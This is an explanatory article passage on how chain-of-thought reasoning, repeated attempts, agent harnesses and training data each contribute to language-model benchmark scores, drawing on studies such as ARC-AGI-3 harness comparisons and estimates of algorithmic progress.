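| Cal and Ann | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

Each row depends only on the row above it and one swap, so each step is easy for a model that writes out the rows. A model that answers immediately has to combine all the swaps in a single pass through its layers.

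Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, tested a version of this task in which each event rearranges five items. A model with 27 billion parameters got 3 of 100 two-event sequences right without visible reasoning, and 96 right when it wrote intermediate steps. Reading the events was probably not the difficulty, because even a model with 0.8 billion parameters got 296 of 299 one-event sequences right. With two events, that smaller model got only 2 of 299 right. The wrong answers typically repeated the latest event as if it were the final arrangement.

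Models have to write more to solve longer lists. In November 2026, Lee gave current models lists of up to 1,000 room swaps. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved all five of the longest lists. Its reasoning typically took 3,092 tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or roughly 30 tokens per swap. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra solved four of five lists with 300 swaps but none with 1,000, because it reached its limit of 32,768 output tokens every time before giving an answer.

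### What written steps make computable

Each token the model writes gives it another pass through its layers. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as increasing the model's effective depth in proportion to the length of its output.

Complexity theory makes this precise by identifying which problems a design can solve for inputs of every length. A transformer that answers immediately, with realistic numerical precision, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Addition is in TC⁰, but tracking five items through any number of rearrangements probably isn't. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that this task is as hard as any in NC¹, a larger class. Tracking four or fewer items needs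 only a fixed number of layers because shortcuts exist.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the range of problems a transformer can solve changes with the number of intermediate tokens it is allowed to write.

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What becomes computable |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
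| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including tracking the swaps |
| About n² | Whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The gaps between the rows depend on the assumption that TC⁰ does not contain every problem solvable in polynomial time. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that most researchers believe this but nobody has proved it. The positive results also use slightly idealised transformers.

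Feng and colleagues proved similar results for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving simultaneous linear equations. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a model with a fixed number of layers that answers directly would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem to solve these tasks. By contrast, a model of constant size can write out a full solution, using five layers for arithmetic and four for equations. In their experiments, three-layer models trained on written solutions were almost always right, while models trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60%.

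In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained separate models with and without written solutions, so the solutions might have helped simply by teaching the models more during training. To test this, they also trained some models to predict the intermediate results but never fed those results back in as input. On rearrangements of five items, only the models that could use the written results did well. The others mostly stayed near 20%, the score expected from guessing.

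These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but they don't show that training will find them. They also concern inputs of unlimited length. A model could in principle combine 1,000 swaps in pairs, keep combining the results in pairs, and finish in ten rounds, fewer than the number of layers in most large models. So the theoretical limit cannot explain why a 27-billion-parameter model failed with two events. The model has enough layers, but it evidently never learned to use them for this task in a single pass, perhaps because people usually write such procedures out step by step.

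### From worked examples to a single instruction

Researchers found by experiment that written steps help before they had this theory. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) traces the idea to Nye and colleagues, who had models write intermediate computations on "scratchpads", mainly for tasks involving programs. In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a prompt could produce the same behaviour in ordinary word problems if it included a few solved examples with the reasoning as well as the answer.

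Given only eight such examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM got the best score on GSM8K at the time, beating a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 that had a separate model to check its answers. The method worked well only in sufficiently large models. Researchers then found that they could replace the examples with the phrase "Let's think step by step", as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts.

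This instruction, like the "Okay" opening, contains no mathematics, so the gain is elicitation. Li and colleagues mention two other early findings that fit this explanation. Examples with incorrect reasoning still helped, which suggests that they mainly showed the model what form to use. But prompting a model to write a row of dots as long as a solution did not help, because later steps cannot use dots as intermediate results.

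### Repeated attempts and the need for a checker

Another way to use more computation is to run a model repeatedly on the same prompt. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, which it calls coverage. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in public software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% on one attempt and 56% within 250, while the best system of the time fixed 43% on one attempt. With repeated attempts, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems.

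The increase was regular enough for Brown and colleagues to fit a formula to most of the curves. If c is coverage and k is the number of attempts,

c ≈ exp(a × k^b),

where a and b are negative constants fitted for each model and task. As k grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and coverage approaches 100%. For several models, each tenfold increase in attempts added a similar number of percentage points over much of the range.

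As with Codex, higher coverage helps a user only if something can pick out the right answer. Brown and colleagues tested three ways to do this for ordinary mathematics problems: taking the most common answer, taking the answer rated highest by a reward model (a model trained to score responses), and combining the two. Taking the most common answer fails when the right one appears only once in a thousand attempts. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on the MATH benchmark rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but accuracy with the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

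Automatic checkers can also be wrong. About 11% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same program, and the tests for 35 of 122 programming problems rejected some solutions known to be correct.

Repeated attempts are a poor substitute for written steps when checking an answer is as hard as finding it. Suppose a program must work out where five people, one to a room, end up after a series of room swaps. There are 120 possible arrangements, so random guessing would produce the right one within 256 attempts 88% of the time. But identifying the correct guess would still require following the swaps.

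### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

The UK AI Security Institute measured how much recent models gain from more computation in June 2026. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested three generations of models from each of two companies, Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. The five main benchmarks were:

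- TerminalBench, 86 tasks at a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, 100 tasks in real software projects
- FrontierMath, 12 very hard mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam, 100 expert questions from many fields, without multiple choice
- HealthBench, 100 difficult medical conversations scored against doctors' criteria

They also reused earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, which brought the total to 12 models. One test was a set of 71 hacking exercises, and the other was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

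Each run had a budget of 5 million to 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. When its context passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part and continued from the summary (context compaction). On the main benchmarks, it could submit up to 999 answers in a run. After each one, it was prompted to refine the answer or try another approach. The run ended early if a second model judged three or more answers in a row to be equivalent. In half of the runs, the model was told whether each answer was right (or its score, on HealthBench), and in the other half it was told only that its answer had been saved.

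The table shows the average gain when the budget increases from the largest in common use to the largest in the study. The last column shows this gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
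| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench barely changed because its usual budget was already close to the study's limit. All six models were still improving at that limit, and all ten models tested on the hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and hundreds of times more tokens made almost no difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, five of the six models levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens without feedback.

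The FrontierMath gain is uncertain. It amounts to about 1.4 problems out of 12 and varied widely between models, and the newer models may have seen some of the problems in training.

Letting models resubmit answers raised scores on all five main benchmarks, with gains of 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 9 when they were not. The 9-point gain is the better measure of what the weights could do alone, because feedback on each answer comes from outside the model. Even 9 points overstates this ability, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, whether or not the model could have told which one. When they scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro.

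HealthBench scores also rose by 14 points with resubmission, which seems at odds with the flat result in the table. The models usually got most of this gain in about three submissions, so much of it may have come within the usual budget. Some of the gain may also be luck, because a language model graded the answers and its scores were noisy. The best of several noisy scores would tend to be higher even if the answers were no better.

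Splitting a token budget across several attempts can also increase the share of questions a model solves. With 5 million tokens per question on Humanity's Last Exam, one long run solved 42% of the questions on average, while ten runs of 500,000 tokens solved 61% at least once. On FrontierMath, the same split raised the average only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with the ten shorter runs.

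### Missing steps and missing knowledge

Because the weights stay the same in these comparisons, a claim that an ability was "already present" needs to specify the inference budget. Claude Sonnet 5.5 can follow 1,000 swaps if it may write about 28,000 tokens of reasoning, but it may not be able to do so with only 1,000 tokens. With a large enough budget, longer reasoning draws out an ability that the weights already supported, but the same model lacks that ability for a user who can only use short answers.

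Some tasks are limited by the number of reasoning steps the model takes. The list of swaps, for example, contains everything needed for the answer, and the model only has to work through it. Other tasks require information the model lacks, such as the result of last night's match. Reasoning steps can produce facts that no training text contained, such as the product of two long numbers nobody has multiplied before, but only if those facts follow from what the model knows or has been given.

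Extra attempts helped Pythia models with math but not with competitive programming. A Pythia model with only 160 million parameters solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one attempt and 57% within 10,000, although lucky guesses may account for some of the increase. No Pythia model, even the one with 12 billion parameters, solved any of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. If so, more such data would help with those problems, while more attempts would be mostly wasted.

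The reason for the models' flat scores on HealthBench is less clear. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked medical knowledge, but noisy grading or the way the researchers ran the test could also explain the result. Giving the models the relevant medical facts in the prompt would help to settle this. If scores then rose sharply, missing knowledge was probably the main limit.

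Training also affects how much a model gains from a larger budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. Newer models solved more tasks in at least two runs on all six benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues could compare them, and the extra tasks were often harder. The newer models used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six. A comparison at a small fixed budget can therefore miss much of what training added.

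## What harnesses add to a fixed model

Longer reasoning and repeated attempts give a model more time to work with the same information. A harness can also give it new information by running programs, searching the web or retrieving notes from earlier work. Researchers can therefore test one model in several harnesses to see how much of its score depends on the software around it.

### The parts of a harness

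A model keeps nothing between calls, so it can use a result from an earlier call only if the harness puts that result back into the prompt.

This matters a lot in ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize (2026) launched in March 2026. Players are not told the rules or goals, so they have to experiment. On each turn, the harness sends the model a text version of the screen and some record of earlier turns. The model replies with an action, the harness passes it to the game, and the new screen goes into the next prompt.

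Most harnesses have some or all of these parts:

| Part | What it does | What the model lacks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | State the task and suggest a way of working | Knowledge of what the user wants |
| Tools | Search the web, run programs, take actions | Outside information, exact calculation, a way to act |
| Memory | Stores notes and results between calls | Anything it worked out in an earlier call |
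| Context management | Shortens the record when it no longer fits in the prompt | Access to a long history |
| Checks | Test the work or have a second copy of the model review it | A reliable sign that something is wrong |
| Stopping rule | Ends the run or sends the model back to work | A safeguard against stopping too early or never |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, used notes and code to play games. The model kept notes in its own shorthand, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for a player's position, load and direction. In a harness called PRO-LONG, it could also run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what appeared on screen. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint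 performance of the model and its tools, because the people who tested the games had no code interpreter.

Some harnesses let the model change parts of the harness. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes one in which a model can save reusable skills, hand work to subagents and rewrite its own prompt.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on games it keeps private. The standard harness is deliberately minimal, works the same way for every company's models, and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The "provider adapter" uses features OpenAI built for its own models to keep the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next and to summarise the older part of a long conversation, which is called compaction.

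Scores depend on how many actions a model takes compared with a human baseline, so a model can lose points on a game it completes. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's percentage score at each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
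| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

At maximum effort, changing the harness raised the score by 35.9 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning off than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning.

At maximum effort, the adapter run cost $17,332 and the standard run cost $26,098, so the gain did not come from higher spending. Across the combinations of game and effort level that the model solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

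OpenAI had explained the likely cause in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI gives no separate score for each setting.

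OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view. The standard harness removes that reasoning, so some of the 35.9 points are better described as a loss that the adapter avoids. The removal may also explain why Astra did better in the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. With private reasoning off, it may have put more of its thinking into notes, which the harness keeps.

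ARC Prize still has a reasonable case for the standard harness. In a reply to OpenAI reported by The Decoder, it said that leaving out provider-specific settings makes comparisons between companies fair. It now reports both the standard score, which measures how well a model does with a minimal memory it has to organise itself, and the adapter score, which measures how well it does with the memory its developer designed for it.

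### A new model or a new harness

Comparing a change of model with a change of harness requires a standard harness that stayed the same, and there is good evidence of that only from September 2026. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that in April it updated 15 games and made the human baseline easier to match by using the median player on each level instead of the second best. The best frontier model's score of 0.26% at the March launch is therefore not strictly comparable with later scores. The official harness that OpenAI described in July may also have differed from September's, which lets a model keep chosen notes throughout a game. By contrast, ARC Prize's late-November testing policy describes the standard harness in almost the same words as its September page.

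GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports its scores in both harnesses.

| | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gain from the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3 | 100 | 29.7 |
| Gain from the newer model | 7.6 | 1.4 | |

Changing the model within the standard harness raised the score by 7.6 points, while changing the harness raised it by nearly five times as much. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so chance could account for some of the 7.6 points, but it could not plausibly account for the gain from the adapter.

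Over a longer period, the models matter more. Scores in the standard harness rose from 0.26% in March to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Changes to the scoring and the harness may explain some of this, but are unlikely to explain most of the 55-point rise between July and September. With better memory alone, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, far below Astra's later score with similar features. Astra evidently had abilities that Sol lacked or used much less reliably, and its score in the standard harness understated them.

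Comparing scores from different harnesses can hide the harness's effect. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column, without naming the harness. The Next Web says that the first figure comes from the standard harness and the second from the adapter, and that comparisons between them spread widely, including in its own coverage. The 92-point difference therefore reflects a change of harness as well as a change of model.

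One result suggests that a harness could have raised the scores of July's models even further. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, compared with 30.16% in ARC Prize's own test. Strands Agents ran its test itself, and outside developers can normally use only the public games, which they can study while they build. The result shows that a harness can get an older model through games of this kind, but not how well the same harness would do on unseen games.

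### Harnesses for research questions and programming

ARC-AGI-3 depends unusually heavily on memory, so its results may not carry over to other work. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared harnesses on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Five models attempted 139 questions three times each in three harnesses:

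- ReAct, a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools
- a team of three roles, in which a planner divides up the task, an actor carries it out and a rater asks for revisions or ends the run
- a plan-then-execute harness, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then follows it in a fresh prompt

Starace predicted before the experiment that the most capable models would show smaller differences between harnesses. This looked roughly right on the 53 easier questions. The gap between the best and worst harness was 23 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, compared with 13 for Claude Opus 4.7, 6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4 for GPT-5.5.

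Results on the 86 harder questions did not match the prediction, but the size of the gaps depends on how Starace treats runs that crashed because of a software fault. Counting them as wrong gives gaps of 20 points for Haiku, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 14 for Opus, 17 for Gemini and 6 for GPT-5.5. Leaving them out raises Sonnet's gap to 22 and Opus's to 28, the largest in the study. The fault affected about a fifth of Opus's runs in two of the three harnesses, and if it occurred more often on difficult questions, the 28 points would be too high. The gap does not decline steadily from weaker models to stronger ones under either method.

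The smallest gaps are little evidence that the harnesses differ. Each gap is the highest of three scores minus the lowest, so it can never be negative, and chance alone will usually produce a gap of a few points even if the harnesses are equally good.

Tools may also explain part of the Opus result. The two structured harnesses gave models a search tool and a text editor, whereas ReAct gave them a web browser. On the harder questions, only ReAct fell clearly behind for Opus and Sonnet. Starace also ran every model with reasoning turned off to save money. A separate planning step may help a model more in that setting than it would help one that already plans in its own reasoning.

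Structured harnesses made fewer tool calls than ReAct but recovered from mistakes more often on the harder questions. Gemini with plan-then-execute was the cheapest of the 15 combinations at both levels and the most accurate on the harder questions. As in the ARC-AGI-3 tests, a better harness was not necessarily more expensive.

In programming, a harness sometimes improved a fixed model's results. Jain (2026), in *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, had OpenAI models build the same web service ten times with a harness and ten times without. Every agent got a detailed brief, and the harness added formal specifications, examples and automatic feedback during the work. A run succeeded only if the service passed all 178 tests in a separate set that the agents never saw.

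| | Successful runs | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, no harness | 3 of 10 | not reported here |
| GPT-6 Luna, with harness | 10 of 10 | $0.27 |
| GPT-6 Sol, no harness | 10 of 10 | $0.41 |
| GPT-6 Sol, with harness | 10 of 10 | $2.68 |

For Luna, the cheaper model, a difference this large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. With the harness, Luna matched Sol at a third less cost. For Sol, the harness used more than ten times as many tokens, and the tests measured no improvement. Sol was already passing every test, so this task could not show whether a harness would help it with harder tasks.

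### Training a model to do without its harness

If a harness helps by making a model follow a good procedure, developers could train the model to follow that procedure without the harness, as they already have with chain of thought. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested when such training works.

Researchers put a small model in a harness, recorded everything the model and harness did, and trained a second model to reproduce the records without the harness. The tasks included generating correctly nested brackets and solving Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box to a target. In one harness, a checker estimated after each step how likely the model was to finish correctly, and sent it back to an earlier step when the estimate fell. In the other, a search program kept a list of positions to explore and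 used the model to choose which moves to try.

A student of the same size as the original model stayed well below the model with its harness. Between 1,000 and 20,000 records, longer training and different record formats made little difference. Three other changes did narrow or close the gap:

- Larger students matched the original model with its harness and eventually overtook it.
- With a simpler harness, which deleted a fixed number of tokens after an error and tried again, a student of the original size caught up on problems like those in its training.
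- On arithmetic problems, a model trained to write out more steps caught up with a shorter-reasoning model that had a search harness.

Gai and colleagues explain the gap with a route-finding problem. Suppose a network has one-way links from A to B, from A to C and from C to D, and the question is whether D can be reached from A. The model only answers questions about single links, such as "Is there a link from A to C?" The harness keeps one list of places it has reached and another of places it still has to explore. Starting at A, it finds B and C. B leads nowhere, but C leads to D, so the answer is yes. With n places, the harness needs at most about n² questions, each of which a model can answer by simple lookup.

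A student without the harness has to do the whole search itself. Merrill and Sabharwal's results on chain of thought imply that a transformer can solve this problem by writing about n² tokens, but almost certainly not by writing only about log n. Gai and colleagues prove that training on the harness's records cannot remove this limit, because no setting of the weights would work. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect trouble when a model has to replace a long search with a short answer, but it is much less of an obstacle for current models that reason over tens of thousands of tokens.

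The same gap appeared in competition mathematics. Gai and colleagues placed Qwen3-1.7B in a harness that arranges model calls in a tree, with some proposing solutions and others combining them. With 85 calls per problem, the model got 43.6% right. The same model, trained on transcripts of these runs, levelled off near 36% when answering in a single run. Training more parameters in the adapter added only 2.2 points, but a student model with four billion parameters closed the gap.

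That last result may mean that the larger student had room to learn the procedure, as Gai and colleagues argue, or only that it was already better at mathematics. All the students also learned by copying records. Reinforcement learning, which lets a model find a procedure that suits it, might do better, as it did when Morris and colleagues trained only 13 parameters.

Training can also make a model more dependent on a harness. OpenAI's models learn to solve long tasks with their earlier reasoning available, so they may do worse when a harness discards it. Developers increasingly train a model and its harness to suit each other, which makes it harder to tell which one produced a gain.

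### Whether stronger models gain less

For a fixed task, the gain from a harness must eventually shrink, because no score can exceed 100%. This accounts for the fall in the gain from 35.9 to 29.7 points between the two versions of Astra. Both scored close to 100% with the adapter, so the gain was roughly the gap between the standard score and 100%. Faisal's figures for Google's Gemini 4 Argon show the same pattern, with a score of 49.8% in the standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter, a gain of 47.7 points.

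Below that ceiling, a stronger model can gain more from a harness. Sol gained 25 points from better memory and the more capable Astra gained 36, although the two tests used different games. In Starace's study, Opus gained more from a structured harness than Sonnet did on the harder questions, however the crashed runs were counted. A harness that includes a planning step helps only a model that can write a useful plan and follow it. Gains therefore seem to be largest on tasks a model can almost do alone, and as models improve, harder tasks come within that range. A forecaster who tracked only one old benchmark would see harnesses become less important, while users who moved on to harder work might see no decline.

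There is better evidence that newer models now do some of what a harness used to do. Astra scored far higher than Sol with only a minimal memory, and ARC Prize found Astra's notes more precise and compact than other models'. But even GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 30 points lower when it had to rely on such notes. Training now provides part of the gain from better memory, but in late 2026 a large part still came from outside the weights.

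### When a harness adds an ability

Keeping a model's own reasoning from one turn to the next is close to pure elicitation. Everything the adapter carried over came from Astra itself or from screens it had already seen, so the adapter added no knowledge of the games. A web search for last night's result, by contrast, gives the model information it did not have.

Jain's harness lies in between. It made an existing ability reliable, partly by giving Luna new information. Luna had already succeeded three times in ten without the specifications and error reports that the harness supplied.

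Search harnesses are harder to classify because, as with longer reasoning, the result depends on the token budget. A model with a harness can find a route that the model alone cannot find in one short answer, but the model alone might find it with room to write out the search. A fair comparison requires the same number of tokens for both. Otherwise, a harness that calls a model 85 times will be credited with gains that more computation would have produced without it.

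Researchers can separate the two kinds of gain by replacing each outside part of a harness with something the model produces itself. For example, they can replace a test result with the model's own review. The UK AI Security Institute's experiments on repeated answers come close to this. In those experiments, most of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam disappeared when models were not told whether each answer was right.

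## Dividing measured progress among compute, data, algorithms and elicitation

When a company releases a new model, it has usually changed the training compute, the data, the training method and the harness all at once. To compare these changes, researchers convert each one into an equivalent amount of training compute.

### The compute multiplier

An improvement's compute multiplier is how many times as much training compute the old method would need to match the new one. If a model needs 10²⁴ training operations to score 50% on a test, and better data cuts that to a quarter, the multiplier is 4. Effective compute is the multiplier times the compute used, so a model trained on the better data with 10²⁴ operations has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

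Gains from different sources multiply together, so researchers usually calculate each source's share of progress from logarithms. If a company uses ten times the compute and a method that doubles effective compute, effective compute grows 20-fold. Compute accounts for 77% of that growth (ln 10 / ln 20) and the method for 23%.

This calculation assumes that the multiplier is the same at every scale, so on a graph of score against the logarithm of compute, the new curve must be parallel to the old one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) quotes an example from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in which a multiplier of 2 lets a company reach 40% on a coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. If the curves had different slopes, the percentage saved would change with the budget.

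Researchers also need a scale on which to compare models that took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a single capability number and related it to training compute F by

capability = k ln F + b,

where k measures how much compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb, the multiplier is exp(Δb/k). They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. That gives exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year. However, using Llama 2 alone gives 4 times a year and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, because a small change in k has a large effect on the result.

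A single number also hides differences between skills. On a version of this scale in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to *AI software progress* by the research group Epoch AI. On software engineering alone, Claude led by 167 to 164. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures that lean towards programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. The measured rate of progress therefore depends partly on the choice of tests.

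### Estimates from past models

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a scaling law to 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and allowed parameters and tokens to become more effective each year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a margin of error from 5 to 14 months. That rate implies that algorithmic progress multiplied effective compute by about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, which is 58% of the growth in effective compute on a log scale.

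This division does not isolate the effect of data. Training on more tokens counts as scaling because it takes more compute, while training on better tokens counts as algorithmic progress. In the fitted model, 57% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3 comes from more parameters, 36% from more tokens and 6% from getting more out of each token. Ho and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of that 6% came from better text and how much from algorithms that learned more from the same text.

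In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro to study 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The best models' training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, and they attribute 80% to 90% of those models' performance to compute. Improvements shared across the field had a multiplier of 7.5.

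Efficiency also varied by developer, with some up to 61 times as efficient as small ones. Mertens and colleagues list high-quality datasets, fine-tuning and teacher models among the possible reasons, so their "secret sauce" includes both data and method. Models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40. The best model in the sample was GPT-4.5, so the result for frontier models may not hold for later models whose abilities depend more on reinforcement learning.

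### Two changes that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the curves are parallel by training small transformers and LSTMs, the design that dominated language modelling before the transformer. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to bring the loss within 3.4 of its estimated minimum, and 29 times as much to bring it within 2.5.

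The transformer's multiplier therefore grows with scale. Extrapolating to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from LSTMs to transformers gave a multiplier of 352. Rebalancing parameters and tokens, as Chinchilla did, gave a further factor of 3.7, and the other changes they counted gave a combined factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360, and the first two changes account for 88% of that on a log scale. Updating individual components, such as the optimiser or the way a model represents word order, usually gave a multiplier below 2.

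A yearly rate of algorithmic progress can depend on how fast compute budgets grow and which older algorithm is used as the baseline. If a company had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only bought more chips, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM would have kept rising, although its algorithms had not changed. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage of a recent transformer design over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as compute budgets rise. The same design has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer, so by that comparison there is no yearly progress.

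The size of these gains is much less certain than their direction. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the figure of 352 comes from extrapolating across at least four orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% moves the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test different datasets.

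### Why loss misses much of what data does

The loss depends on the test text as well as on the model. A model trained and tested on multiplication tables could reach a loss near zero and still be useless for anything else. To compare models trained on different datasets, researchers need a common test text, and the comparison will show only improvements that help predict that text.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested models on Wikipedia articles and an older collection, the Penn Treebank. Adding thousands of worked proofs to the training data might greatly improve a model's mathematics while barely changing its predictions of Wikipedia. The multiplier of 22,000 would miss most of that gain. That multiplier is 6.5 times the 3,360 that Gundlach and colleagues could account for, but the improvement in task performance from better data could exceed this gap.

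### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is data progress. Developers have moved from lightly filtered web pages to processed and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2 although their architectures are very similar. The two models also differ in post-training and in the amount of training data, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from better pretraining text.

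Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new datasets. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. Gundlach and colleagues cite it in the current version of their paper. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one public dataset and one openly published model recipe (the architecture, the optimiser and settings such as the learning rate). The earliest pair was GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit. The latest was OLMo-2's recipe and UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered with a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model.

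They trained combinations of these from scratch with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, adjusting the number of parameters to suit each budget. Since losses on different datasets are not comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. The table shows the gains from 2019 to 2025 at the largest budget. The total for both changes is the yearly rate compounded over six years.

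| What changed | Multiplier | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset only | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Recipe only | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 |

Improvements from recipes and datasets were largely additive in benchmark points. Patel and Han tested all 49 combinations at a budget of about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Giving each recipe and each dataset a fixed number of points explained 88% of the variation in scores. New data therefore helped old recipes as well as new ones. The two multipliers, 12.0 and 3.7, have a product of 44, but changing both recipe and dataset gave only about 15. Noise, interactions or non-parallel curves could explain the difference.

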